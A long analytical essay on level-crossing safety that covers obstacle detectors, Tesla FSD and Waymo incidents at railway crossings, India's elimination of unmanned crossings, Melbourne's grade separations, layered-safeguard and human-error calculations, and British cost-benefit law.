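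How good the system needs to be depends on whether it controls trains or only advises staff. A camera that advises a signaller can't make detection worse as long as the signaller still looks carefully at every closure, but the signaller may soon stop doing so because the camera is nearly always right. If the camera controls the protecting signal, each miss can send a train towards somebody, so the railway needs to know the miss rate before it switches the system on.

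### Cars that drive themselves

Some cars also use image recognition at crossings. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses cameras to steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible. In September 2025 NBC News interviewed six Tesla drivers who had had problems with FSD at crossings, four of whom provided videos, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Baio (2025) reported in The Independent that drivers said the cars had ignored the crossing or stopped on the tracks. US senators called for a formal investigation in a letter published by Senator Markey's office.

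The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, had already raised the matter with Tesla. On 7 October 2025 it opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents with FSD, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Most involved red traffic lights or driving into the wrong lane, and the agency also included approaches to railroad crossings in the investigation.

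NHTSA went further on 3 December, when its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) included violations at railroad crossings in the definition of the alleged defect. The agency asked Tesla which incidents had happened at crossings, how many miles cars had travelled with FSD engaged, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. The answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April to complete its account of the crashes.

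Incidents continued while the agency waited. In March 2026 a Model 3 on FSD drove through a crossing arm at 23 mph near West Covina, California, according to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles. The driver braked only around the moment of impact. In April a Texas owner said his car had pushed through a gate to the far side of the tracks before he braked. In August a car running the newest version of FSD, 14.3.7, approached flashing lights at 9 mph, slowed and then began to cross as the train came. The journalist Lei Xing, who was in the car, braked in time, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026).

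The West Covina case shows how little time a supervising driver may have. At 23 mph a car covers 10.3 metres a second. If it normally brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it has to start braking about 26 metres before the stopping point. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs 23 metres. That leaves the driver 3 metres, or a third of a second, to decide that the car isn't going to brake. If the car usually brakes a little later and harder, the driver has no time to decide. At 9 mph, a driver can react and stop within about 7 metres, so Xing had a much easier task.

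None of this gives a failure rate. Electrek cites more than 40 reports on social media, but people seldom post videos of cars stopping at crossings as they should. FSD may also have stopped for some lights that its driver would have missed, as the lorry driver at Kerang did. The mileage that NHTSA requested would help in estimating the rate, but the number of crossings FSD encountered with lights flashing would be more useful.

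Driverless taxis have no one at the wheel to supervise. On 7 March 2026 an empty taxi run by Waymo, which operates in several American cities, stopped between a crossing arm and the track in Austin, Texas, and the arm rested on its roof while a train went by. Waymo said in The Independent's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm* (2026) that the car had made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres from the rails, and that its vehicles had safely driven over railroad crossings millions of times. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*, the lights had only just begun to flash, and stopping before the arm risked a collision from behind.

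Drivers who are too close to stop when the British warning sequence begins have enough time to continue across. The Waymo car neither continued across nor stopped short of the arm. Waymo then paused some of its routes over crossings, as MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss* reported.

On 17 November 2026 another Waymo car got stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the gates down and the lights flashing. It reversed out through the gate arm, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. Entering the tracks without room to leave them was an error, but breaking the arm to get out was right.

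A car can also obey the lights and still be in a collision. In February 2026, a Waymo car was waiting at a crossing in Mountain View, California. The gates had just lifted but the red lights were still flashing when it and the SUV that had stopped behind it collided, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The SUV's driver may have expected the Waymo to leave as soon as the gates were up, as many drivers do.

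A software error, unlike a driver's, can recur in every car that runs the same software. NHTSA found several FSD incidents at a single road junction in Joppa, Maryland, and understood that Tesla had since acted to correct the problem there. A correction for human drivers would have to reach each person separately. Until someone notices a software fault, however, thousands of cars may approach the same kind of crossing with it.

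### The work that people are left with

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from chemical plants and aircraft to examine what happens to operators when designers automate their work. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job overlook that their own errors can be a major source of trouble, and that they still leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little to support the person doing them.

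Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would for routine work. But they have had less practice, because the machine does that work. They also need time to build up a picture of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, whereas somebody who takes over in an emergency has to act on minimal information.

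After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens, so watching the machine closely does not solve the problem. Designers therefore add an alarm, but nobody may notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. NHTSA is examining a modern version of this problem in a separate investigation into whether Tesla's FSD recognises when visibility is too poor and warns the driver to take over. It stepped up that investigation in March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026).

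Andrew Hall of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) made a similar point in June 2026, after a death at Stratford station on London Underground's automatic Jubilee line. He wrote that companies automate where the costs and benefits justify it, which often leaves people with the parts that are hard to automate. He added that people are not suited to being under-stimulated while supervising an automatic task and then having to adapt quickly to a critical one.

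A signaller in charge of an obstacle detector gets little practice at dealing with real obstructions. At the middle threshold in the invented example, the crossing has about 40 alarms a year. If five signallers share the work, each handles eight alarms a year and meets a real obstacle about once every 17 months. By comparison, a signaller who checks the same crossing on a screen does so more than 30 times in an eight-hour shift. When an alarm is genuine, the signaller with the detector may have forgotten what a real obstruction looks like on the camera, or which steps the procedure requires.

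Bainbridge also explained when automation works better. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it, and if a failure develops within seconds, people are too slow to be the safeguard. An obstacle detector follows this advice. When it finds something or breaks down, the train stops at a red signal and the signaller can take several minutes to investigate. FSD does not, because when the car fails to stop for a crossing, the safeguard is a driver with perhaps a third of a second to spare. A car can also stop safely before a crossing, so better recognition may solve much of the problem. Until then, drivers are told to pay attention, which Bainbridge thought nobody could do for long.

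Obstacle detectors remove one group of errors, the slips and lapses in a signaller's routine check. They add errors by designers who choose the wrong threshold, maintainers who leave dirt on the LiDAR's glass, and signallers who have stopped believing the alarm. The exchange is worthwhile where the protecting signal stays red by default, because designers can test their choices in advance and correct a fault at every crossing, while a signaller's lapse has to be caught within seconds. Signallers' errors need separate attention. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, on simulators if necessary, and noted that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely have to step in. Signallers who see a genuine obstruction only once every few months should rehearse for one far more often.

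## Closing the crossing

A railway can close the crossing and the road with it, or keep the route by building a bridge or underpass (grade separation). Either way, drivers can no longer miss a red light there, and signallers can no longer open the road too soon. Signallers also no longer need to rehearse for a vehicle on the rails at that site.

Closing a crossing costs little in construction, but everyone who used it has to go another way. A bridge keeps the route but costs much more and still lengthens the trip. If a footbridge has to be 6 metres above the rails to clear the trains and overhead wires, and its ramps rise 1 metre in every 20 for wheelchair users, each ramp is 120 metres long. Walking both ramps at 1.2 metres per second takes 200 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds straight across a two-track line. A pedestrian underpass can involve less change in height, because people are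 shorter than trains, but it requires drainage and lighting.

### India's unmanned crossings

In April 2013 India had 31,254 level crossings, of which 12,582 were unmanned (Muthyanolla, 2026, *Level Crossing Accidents Fell Sharply, but Some States Remain at Risk*). Unmanned crossings have no gatekeeper, and Indian law makes road users wholly responsible for crossing them safely. By 31 January 2019 the railway had nevertheless removed all the unmanned crossings on its broad-gauge network, the wide-track lines that make up most of the system.

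The table combines figures from several replies to parliament, including the Ministry of Railways' *Unmanned Railway Level Crossings* (2019), *Rail Accidents* (2018) and *Prevention of Rail Accidents* (2019).

| Period (April to March) | Unmanned crossings removed | Accidents at unmanned crossings | Deaths in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 1,148 | 52 | 130 |
| 2015–16 | 1,253 | 30 | 58 |
| 2016–17 | 1,503 | 20 | 40 |
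| 2017–18 | 1,565 | 10 | 26 |
| 2018–19 | 3,479 | 3 | 16 |
| April to October 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the 1,102 removed in 2013–14, the total comes to 10,050 in six years.

Accidents fell faster than the number of crossings. In 2013–14 there were 49 accidents at an average of about 12,000 unmanned crossings, or 4.1 per 1,000. In 2017–18 there were 10 at about 6,700, or 1.5 per 1,000. The remaining crossings were safer on average, so the fall in their number cannot explain the whole decline in accidents. The railway may have dealt with the most dangerous ones first. It had also hired contract workers called "Gate Mitras" (gate friends) to advise drivers at the roadside. By April 2017 they stood at 3,941 crossings, about half of those still officially unmanned. The Railway Convention Committee's *Safety Provisions at Unmanned Level Crossings* (2017), a report by Indian MPs, also lists 1,419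 street plays and 108 million text messages among the safety measures in 2016.

### Most of the last crossings got a gatekeeper

The ministry counted a crossing as eliminated if the railway closed it, diverted its road to a neighbouring crossing or bridge, built a bridge or underpass, or gave it a gatekeeper. In its replies to parliament, the ministry did not break down the total by method, but other figures allow an estimate of the breakdown for the final year.

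India had 19,507 manned crossings on 1 April 2018, according to the Ministry of Railways. The ministry's *Eliminating Unmanned Level Crossings* (2019) puts the number a year later at 21,340. The railway removed 631 manned crossings in the same year, according to The Machinist, an Indian manufacturing magazine. Gatekeepers must therefore have started work at about 2,464 crossings (the net increase of 1,833 plus the 631 removed), which is 71% of the 3,479 unmanned crossings eliminated. The true share may be a little lower, because some new gates may have been on new lines. Closure, diversion and bridges would account for the other thousand or so.

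Speed was probably one reason. In 2017 the railway planned to remove the last 4,943 unmanned broad-gauge crossings over three years. After a deadly accident in Uttar Pradesh, the minister gave priority to gatekeepers, according to The News Minute's *Railways eliminate 3478 unmanned level crossings claims only one left*. The railway eliminated 1,714 crossings in September 2018 alone. It had built only 1,183 underpasses and subways in all of 2016–17.

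Another obstacle was that the District Magistrate, a state official, had to approve closing a crossing, diverting its road or building a subway. The ministry mentions no such condition for hiring gatekeepers, though it described them as "not an ideal and cost economic proposition". The head of the Railway Board told the MPs that only 45 of the 4,943 crossings had so little traffic that the railway could perhaps simply close them.

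Gatekeepers still made a large difference. Between 2012 and 2017 there were 199 accidents at unmanned crossings and 21 at manned ones, although India had far more manned crossings. Each year there were about 3.8 accidents per 1,000 unmanned crossings, 17 times the rate of 0.22 per 1,000 at manned ones. Manned crossings generally have more traffic, so the difference in risk per traverse was probably larger. At the rates for 2017–18, the 2,464 converted crossings would have had about four accidents a year without gatekeepers, compared with about one every two years at the average rate for manned crossings.

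### The school van at Cuddalore

On the morning of 8 July 2025 a passenger train hit a school van at gate 170 in Semmankuppam, in the Cuddalore district of Tamil Nadu. Three pupils aged 10, 15 and 16 died. The crossing had a gatekeeper but no interlocking, so the train's signals did not depend on whether the gate was shut.

Southern Railway first said that the gate had been closed and that the gatekeeper had wrongly opened it because the van driver was in a hurry, but the driver and a surviving pupil told reporters they had found it open. According to DT Next's *Cuddalore train accident*, the gatekeeper closed the gate at 7:06 am, and motorcyclists then forced him to open it partly.

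The railway's inquiry heard a simpler explanation from the stationmaster at Alapakkam, who testified that the gatekeeper had called at 7:25 and admitted forgetting to close the gate, according to Anbuselvan (2025), in *Gateman forgot to close gate*. In a recording of an earlier call between the two men, the gatekeeper had reported the gate closed, according to The News Minute's *Cuddalore train accident*. He was also reportedly asleep when the van arrived.

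If the gatekeeper forgot, he had a lapse; if he gave in to an impatient driver, he committed a violation under pressure. If he knew the gate was open when he reported it closed, he committed a more serious violation. An inquiry has to decide between these accounts to judge him fairly, but the choice hardly affects the engineering. If the signals had been interlocked with the gate, they would have held the train at red while the gate was open, whatever the reason.

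Interlocking would still have let the gatekeeper open the gate in an emergency. On Indian railways, Muthyanolla explains, a gatekeeper can open an interlocked gate for an ambulance, and the signals on both sides then stay at red. The red signals protect the ambulance only if an approaching train still has room to stop. Without approach locking, a gatekeeper could open the gate after that point and cause the same kind of collision as at Moreton-on-Lugg.

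The gatekeeper at gate 170 was responsible for looking out for the train, which the van driver would have had to do at an unmanned crossing. The accident rates suggest that gatekeepers do this much better than drivers. But when a gatekeeper fails, the driver is less likely to notice, because an open gate gives the driver a reason to relax. The surviving pupil said that they had seen the open gate and thought the train had passed.

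The railway suspended the gatekeeper, and police arrested him. The minister also halved the traffic threshold for interlocking a gate from 20,000 to 10,000, according to The Week's *TN train-van collision Vaishnaw orders 15-day safety drive mission mode interlocking* (2025). Traffic is measured as the number of trains per day multiplied by the number of vehicles. In April 2026 the Railway Board told its regional managers to speed up the work at 1,228 crossings, according to ThePrint's *Complete automatic closure system installation at 1,228 level crossings* (2026). A crossing with 50 trains and 150 vehicles a day scores 7,500, which is below the new threshold, so its gatekeeper would still work without interlocking, even if one of the vehicles is a school van.

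On 17 July 2026 a train hit a car carrying schoolchildren at another staffed crossing where the gate was open, in West Bengal's Murshidabad district. Five people died, including a passing cyclist. Police arrested the gatekeeper, and the railway suspended a track inspector, according to The Hitavada's *5 killed as train hits pool car at open level crossing* (2026).

An underpass at gate 170 would have removed the gatekeeper's opportunity for error. Southern Railway said it had approved and fully funded one but had waited more than a year for the district's permission. The District Collector replied that officials were still checking this. The Week's *3 accidents involving train-road traffic collisions in 3.5 years Railway minister* (2025) reports that the railway had approved bridges or underpasses for 11 of the district's 92 crossings, and that seven underpasses could not go ahead without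 the state's consent.

### What Melbourne paid for

Victoria's state government has chosen the expensive option of removing level crossings in Melbourne. During its 2014 election campaign, the Labor Party promised to remove 50, and once in office it raised the target to 110 by 2030. The government had removed more than 80 by 2025. Engineers lowered some lines into trenches, raised others on viaducts and built road bridges elsewhere. By 2017 the estimated cost of the first 50 was A$8.3 billion, or A$166 million each, including new stations and track.

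Safety alone could hardly justify that price. If each of the 50 crossings had ten times the death rate of a British half-barrier crossing, or 27 deaths per 1,000 crossings a year, removing them would prevent 1.35 deaths a year, or about 68 in half a century. That is roughly A$120 million per death prevented, while Australian governments usually value preventing a death at around A$5 million. The removals do ensure that no train can hit a car at those 50 places again, but collisions at any one crossing are so rare that the effect on the city's total is hard to measure.

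The other main purpose was to reduce traffic delays. If each train closes a road for 90 seconds and closures do not overlap, 20 trains an hour shut it for half the time and 40 trains shut it completely. A railway that wants to run more trains in the rush hour must block the road for longer or separate it from the tracks. Grade separation helps drivers, bus passengers and ambulances as well as train passengers, most of whom were never likely to be in a collision.

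But ranking sites partly by congestion favours busy suburbs. In January 2026, two people died in the same state at a crossing near Cressy, on a quiet unsealed road outside the programme.

### Where the risk goes

People who can no longer use one crossing may go to another. If collisions grow in proportion to traffic, closing one crossing and sending its users to an identical one nearby prevents no collisions. If they grow with the square root of traffic, as in the earlier example, merging two equally busy crossings cuts expected collisions by about 30%. Closure prevents more collisions if the remaining crossing is better protected, and can cause more if it is worse protected. At Pewsey, closing a footbridge roughly doubled the number of walkers on the crossing where Shirley Pope later died.

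Some people will climb the fence to avoid a detour, since skipping an extra kilometre saves a walker 14 minutes. If one in ten users of a closed footpath crossing keeps crossing illegally, and each illegal crossing is five times as dangerous because there are no boards and no proper view, half the original risk remains (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). If each is ten times as dangerous, the closure does not reduce the risk at all. Fences and a short alternative route can therefore matter as much as the closure itself.

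Indian statistics suggest that an official count can miss many accidents. The Commission of Railway Safety, which investigates train accidents, recorded 91 accidents at crossings in 2013–14 and one in 2024–25. Muthyanolla reports that the National Crime Records Bureau recorded 2,547 railway crossing accidents in 2014, 1,788 in 2019 and 1,892 in 2024. The bureau's figures probably include many pedestrians hit by trains that were not damaged. If so, the programme nearly ended the collisions it was meant to prevent but did much less for pedestrians. The figures don't show how many of these pedestrians were crossing where the railway had closed a route.

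Whether Indian bridges are good value also depends on which of the two counts is used. By April 2025 the railway had approved 4,402 bridges and underpasses at a cost of about ₹1 trillion, or ₹229 million each (about US$2.7 million). At that price, replacing all of India's roughly 17,000 manned crossings would cost ₹3.9 trillion. By the minister's count, this would prevent about one collision a year, since there had been three at manned crossings in a little over three years. If bridges would also have prevented even a tenth of the accidents in the police figures, the number would be nearly 200. At the recent rate of 500 to 600 removals a year, replacing all the crossings would take about 30 years, so interlocking has to protect many of them in the meantime.

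Cheaper measures can save more lives with the same money. For $4 million, the price of one American bridge in the early 2000s, a highway authority could buy central panels for 267 gated crossings at $15,000 per crossing. At the regulator's effectiveness value of 0.75, the panels would prevent as many collisions as bridges at 200 similar crossings. The argument is weaker where panels are already in place, or where one crossing is so busy that a single collision could derail a crowded train.

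Bridges also introduce a new error, because drivers of tall lorries misjudge the headroom. In Britain, vehicles hit railway bridges well over a thousand times a year. Designers can prevent most of these collisions at a new underpass by digging it deep enough for any legal lorry. A shallower underpass costs less, but it depends on drivers reading a height sign, and the tallest vehicles still need another way across.

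The effects of a closure on communities are harder to quantify. It can separate farmers from their fields or children from their school, and residents may permanently lose a right of way. Local resistance delayed the removal of India's last unmanned broad-gauge crossing, in Uttar Pradesh. Detours can also cause road deaths, which railway statistics do not count. ORR leaves these judgements to others, so the body responsible for railway safety does not make the final decision to close a path.

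### Why Britain still has more than 5,000

Network Rail closed more than 750 crossings in the five years to March 2014, when it had a separate fund for closures. At 150 a year, closing the 5,453 that remained in May 2025 would take about 36 years. The modelled risk at British crossings fell by about 1.1 fatalities and weighted injuries a year in the early 2010s, but has fallen by less than 0.1 a year since about 2021, after the fund had ended.

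Money is probably not the only reason closures have slowed, since the easiest ones usually come first. About three quarters of the remaining crossings are footpaths or user-worked crossings. Many of the user-worked ones exist because a nineteenth-century railway cut a farm in two and had to let the farmer across. To close one of these, Network Rail has to buy out the right or provide another route. At the average footpath crossing, a bridge would prevent one death in about 530 years, so the legal test of cost against benefit will seldom require a bridge there.

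New crossings also appear. Heritage and minor railways in Britain have about 1,500 crossings, and enthusiasts propose more as they extend or reopen old lines. ORR opposes a new crossing if there is a reasonably practicable alternative, but it can only give an opinion and cannot refuse permission. India banned new level crossings in January 2012 but allowed exceptions, for example where the embankment was too low for an underpass or traffic was light. By 2017 the railway had used these exceptions to keep 636 unmanned crossings on new or converted lines.

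Consent can come quickly after a death, as it did at Chestnut Grove, where the county council granted an emergency closure within two days.

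## Combining layers and deciding how much is enough

Britain will keep most of its level crossings for decades, so their users will continue to depend on some mixture of signs, lights, barriers, locks and railway staff. Engineers can always propose another safeguard, and adding it will nearly always lower the risk a little. The railway therefore has to estimate how much protection a mixture gives and decide when it is enough.

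### How layers multiply

James Reason's paper contrasting the person approach with the system approach also contains the best-known model of combined safeguards. He compared them to a row of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice stops most errors but has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes open, close and move. Some open because a person at the controls does the wrong thing at that moment. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, weaknesses that designers or managers leave in a system, sometimes for decades. At Moreton-on-Lugg, for example, approach locking had been missing for over thirty years before a signaller needed it.

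Giving each hole a probability lets us calculate how often the layers fail together. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a signaller operates a full-barrier crossing 50 times a day, or 18,250 times a year, and wrongly tries to raise the barriers in front of a train once in 10,000 operations. That makes about 1.8 errors a year. The interlocking that should block these errors fails once in 1,000 times. If the two failures are unrelated, the road opens in front of a train 1.8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0018 times a year, or about once in 550 years.

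If staff override the interlocking after one in 100 of the errors it blocks, overrides open the road ten times as often as interlocking failures do, and the interval shrinks to about 50 years. The table shows how the interval changes with each number.

| Invented crossing | Years between openings in front of a train |
|---|---|
| No overrides | 550 |
| Staff override one blocked error in 100 | 50 |
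| The same, with an interlocking ten times as reliable | 54 |
| The same, with a signaller who makes half as many errors | 100 |
| Staff override one blocked error in 1,000 | 270 |

Once overrides cause most of the openings, a much better interlocking adds only four years to the interval. Making overrides rarer adds 220.

Even if each crossing opened the road in front of a train only once every 550 years, a railway with 500 such crossings would have about one of these openings a year, and about ten a year with the overrides. Most would end without a collision because no car would drive onto the crossing before the train passed.

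Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. In general, the chance that two layers both fail is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first already has. Suppose two people check a crossing for obstacles. On one day in 20 there is fog and each misses one obstacle in 10, and on other days each misses one in 200. Overall, each misses about one in 100, so if their checks were independent, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000 times. But because their misses are concentrated on the same foggy days, both miss it about once in 1,900 times.

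The override rate is therefore the least trustworthy number in the example, because it has to apply to people who have already lost track of a train, as the signaller at Helpston had.

### Where error rates come from

Engineers can't test a signaller's lapses thousands of times as they can an interlocking, so they usually estimate human error rates with a method such as HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which dates from the 1980s. The assessor picks the description that best fits the task from a short list, in which each description has a basic error rate, then chooses the conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure, from a second list. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the assessor judges how much of it applies.

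RSSB produced a railway version in 2012 called Railway Action Reliability Assessment, or RARA. Gibson, Mills and colleagues (2013), in *Railway action reliability assessment, a railway-specific approach to human error quantification*, presented it to other specialists. It has eight types of task and 27 conditions, and the formula is

error rate = basic rate × [(M₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

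where M is the maximum multiplier for a condition and p, between 0.1 and 1, is the proportion of it that the assessor thinks applies.

For one of RARA's task types, the basic error rate is between 0.2% and 0.4%. A shortage of time to notice and correct an error can multiply this rate by up to 11. Starting from 0.3%, an assessor who thinks a tenth of this effect applies multiplies by 2 and gets 0.6%. One who thinks half of it applies multiplies by 6 and gets 1.8%, and one who thinks all of it applies multiplies by 11 and gets 3.3%. The estimate therefore varies more than fivefold depending on how severe the assessor judges the time shortage to be.

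Ciani, Guidi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Reliability Analysis for Railway Systems Using Fuzzy Logic*, criticised RARA for this dependence on the assessor. They proposed letting assessors choose phrases such as "low" or "very high", which a program converts into ranges of numbers. Their results agreed with RARA's on four tasks in two scenarios, but they had built their ranges from RARA's values, so the agreement doesn't show that either method is accurate. When two American railway experts applied HEART to the same 22 shunting scenarios, their estimates differed considerably. The formula can also give probabilities above 100%. Three conditions with a multiplier of 11 would turn 0.3% into 399%, so assessors have to cap the answer at 100%.

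Such methods are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. If an assessor is five times too pessimistic about both an old control panel and its replacement, the ratio of their error rates is still right. But the absolute rate matters when deciding whether a lock is worth its price. With an error rate of 0.3% instead of 0.01%, the hypothetical signaller would make 55 errors a year, and even without overrides the road would open in front of a train every 18 years.

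A railway could get a better estimate by logging every time a signaller pressed the button to raise the barriers and the interlocking kept them down, then separating the wrong presses from the equipment faults. A hundred crossings like the invented one would produce about 180 wrong presses a year, enough to estimate the average rate to within about 15%. Near misses are far too rare to give an estimate that precise.

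### Scoring a crossing

Network Rail's All Level Crossing Risk Model gives each crossing two scores. A letter from A (highest) to M (lowest) represents individual risk, the probability that one user comes to harm. A number from 1 (highest) to 13 (lowest) represents collective risk, the average number of deaths and weighted injuries expected among everyone involved, including people on trains. A quiet footpath crossing may therefore have a high individual risk but a low collective risk.

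In February 2009 Network Rail assessed the Moreton-on-Lugg crossing and scored it J6, which it considered low, and found no reason to improve the crossing. A passenger died there eleven months later. Network Rail repeated the assessment in February 2010 and the score was I6, which RAIB described as not significantly different.

A small change in a crossing's estimated risk can be the right response to a rare accident there. The model starts from the accident history of all crossings of the same type and then adjusts for local conditions. Britain has 444 crossings that signallers watch on closed-circuit television, and four people died at them in ten years. A fifth death would raise the estimated rate by a quarter for all 444. If the crossings are alike, the one where the fifth person died is no more dangerous than the rest. If a crossing's score jumped after every accident there, the money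 would go to wherever the last accident happened.

The argument changes if some crossings are worse in a way the score does not capture. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 19 crossings in 20 each have a fatal accident once in 1,000 years on average and the twentieth has one every 100 years, but nobody knows which crossings are the bad ones. A fatal accident at one crossing raises the chance that it is a bad one from 5% to 34%, and nearly triples the estimated risk there.

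At Moreton-on-Lugg, investigators found that approach locking was missing. According to RAIB, the model's local adjustments covered the surroundings, the amount of road and rail traffic and the likelihood that drivers would misuse the crossing, but not the signalling or the signaller. Two crossings that differed only in approach locking would have had the same score as each other, both before and after the accident. Because the model left out the cause of the accident, it could not have responded properly to it.

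Network Rail explained that its risk team concentrated on the point where road and railway meet, where drivers ignoring the lights were the biggest problem. That was reasonable on average, since RSSB had calculated that a little over 8% of accident risk at crossings was within the industry's direct control, mostly through staff error. But that share is probably much larger at crossings where a signaller works full barriers, because drivers find it harder to go round them. RAIB asked Network Rail to include errors by signallers and crossing keepers in its assessments, and to have its risk assessors and signalling engineers talk regularly.

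The scores also depend on the measurements that staff enter, and RAIB has repeatedly criticised how they collect them. *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review by the engineering consultancy Arup for Network Rail and ORR, gave level crossings four out of five on six of eight measures and held them up as an example to the rest of Network Rail. This doesn't contradict RAIB's criticism, because Arup reviewed the procedure and did not check how safe the crossings were. Staff assessed Pewsey under that procedure in 2024 using the wrong sighting distance and the wrong number of walkers.

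### What "reasonably practicable" means

A score ranks crossings but doesn't determine how much to spend on them. The railway decides that through its legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable, using the test of gross disproportion from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) explains that the Court of Appeal put the risk on one side of a scale and the money, time and trouble of preventing it on the other.

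Comparing the two sides in pounds requires a value for preventing a death. ORR's 2021 guidance gave £2 million, and the industry updates the figure every year, most recently in 2025–26 according to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. The value reflects what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death among them, without knowing whose.

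The courts have never set a ratio at which costs become grossly disproportionate to benefits. HSE's rule of thumb is that costs may reach twice the benefit where the risk to the public is low, up to three times for risks to workers and up to ten times where the risk to the public is high. ORR declines to set a factor for crossings because they differ so much.

Some countries adjust the value according to who was at fault. Arup found that Ireland's main-line railway triples it for accidents where the railway has the main duty of care, uses the plain value where it shares that duty with the victim, and halves it where the victim was acting illegally. A passenger's death then counts six times as much as the death of a motorist who drove round a barrier. This follows the person approach, since it justifies spending less to protect people who break the law. But the railway has to decide on a barrier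 before anybody knows whether the next victim will have knowingly taken a risk or missed the lights, and the same barrier may protect both.

ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), whose last word is the industry's abbreviation for the legal test, gives inspectors several rules for the comparison:

- Companies should follow established good practice first. A cost-benefit sum can inform a decision but cannot be the only argument for it.
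- They should judge each piece of equipment separately. If approach locking is worth its cost at one crossing, the railway can't refuse it by quoting the bill for 119.
- Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, although a shortage of resources was what stopped the lights planned for Pewsey.
- Only the company's own costs count, including lost revenue if trains have to slow down. Costs to the public do not.

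Under this last ORR rule, a railway deciding whether to replace half-barriers with full ones would leave out road users' time. The comparison by Evans and Hughes favoured automatic crossings because they save that time. The legal test and an economic calculation for the whole of society can therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same crossing.

Removing a safeguard is harder to justify than declining to add one. ORR accepts removal only if circumstances or knowledge have changed, or if the cost of keeping the safeguard is clearly out of proportion to its safety benefit. In *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, RSSB analyst Gilmartin likewise considers it extremely hard to justify making safety worse to save money.

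### A worked decision

At the invented crossing with one opening in 50 years, a timer that delayed the override by a minute might prevent nine in ten of the openings that overrides cause, or 0.0164 a year. Suppose that one opening in ten ends in a collision and that the average collision does harm equal to one death. The timer would then prevent 0.00164 deaths a year, worth about £3,300 at £2 million each. Over 25 years, with later benefits discounted at 3.5% a year, the total benefit is £54,000, compared with a cost of £150,000 to design, install and maintain the timer.

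| Disproportion factor | Most that the railway must spend | Must it fit the timer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary investment) | £54,000 | No |
| 2 | £108,000 | No |
| 3 | £162,000 | Yes |
| 10 | £540,000 | Yes |

An assessor who classed the risk as low would use a factor of 2 and reject the timer. But if staff override one blocked error in 50 instead of one in 100, the benefit doubles to £108,000, the limit rises to £216,000, and the railway has to fit the timer. So the legal duty depends on how often signallers use the override wrongly, and at a real crossing nobody may have counted this.

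The cost is just as adjustable. If £100,000 of it is for a design that ten crossings share, each crossing costs £60,000 and the timer passes at a factor of 2. ORR expects companies to repeat the calculation with different inputs and take the uncertainty into account. If one uncertain input decides whether an upgrade passes, that input needs a closer look.

Whether an upgrade passes can also depend on how the cost-benefit ratio is calculated. Until 2025, Network Rail's crossing tool added savings in running costs to the safety benefit, whereas RSSB's guidance subtracts them from the cost. Take an upgrade that costs £100,000, saves £60,000 in maintenance and prevents £10,000 of harm. The old tool would give 100 ÷ (10 + 60), or 1.4, while RSSB's method gives (100 − 60) ÷ 10, or 4. If the limit is 2, the upgrade passes under the old tool but fails under RSSB's method. Arup reported that Network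 Rail was about to introduce a new tool closer to RSSB's method.

Some managers hoped such tools would make more of the decisions automatically. Arup disagreed, because a crossing manager knows things that the tool does not include. In the invented case, a manager might know of a remedy that costs far less than a timer, such as a proper procedure for operating the barriers during engineering work, but the calculation would not consider it unless somebody entered it as an option.

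### The gates at Elsenham

On 3 December 2005 Olivia Bazlinton, 14, and Charlotte Thompson, 13, bought tickets at Elsenham station in Essex. The booking office was across the line from their platform, so they had to use the pedestrian crossing to catch the 10:41 to Cambridge. The crossing had miniature stop lights, an alarm and gates that did not lock. With the Cambridge train in front of them, they opened the gate and stepped into the path of a fast train coming the other way, which killed them both.

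The lamp was still red and the alarm was still sounding. According to RAIB's *Investigation into station pedestrian crossings* (2006), the girls were probably intent on catching their train and believed that the alarm was for that train alone. The same belief would have explained the red lamp, so the two warnings were not independent layers, because one mistake could defeat both. Looking was a poor third layer, since users could see an approaching train for only about three seconds before it arrived. A locked gate would have stopped the girls regardless of what they believed about the warnings.

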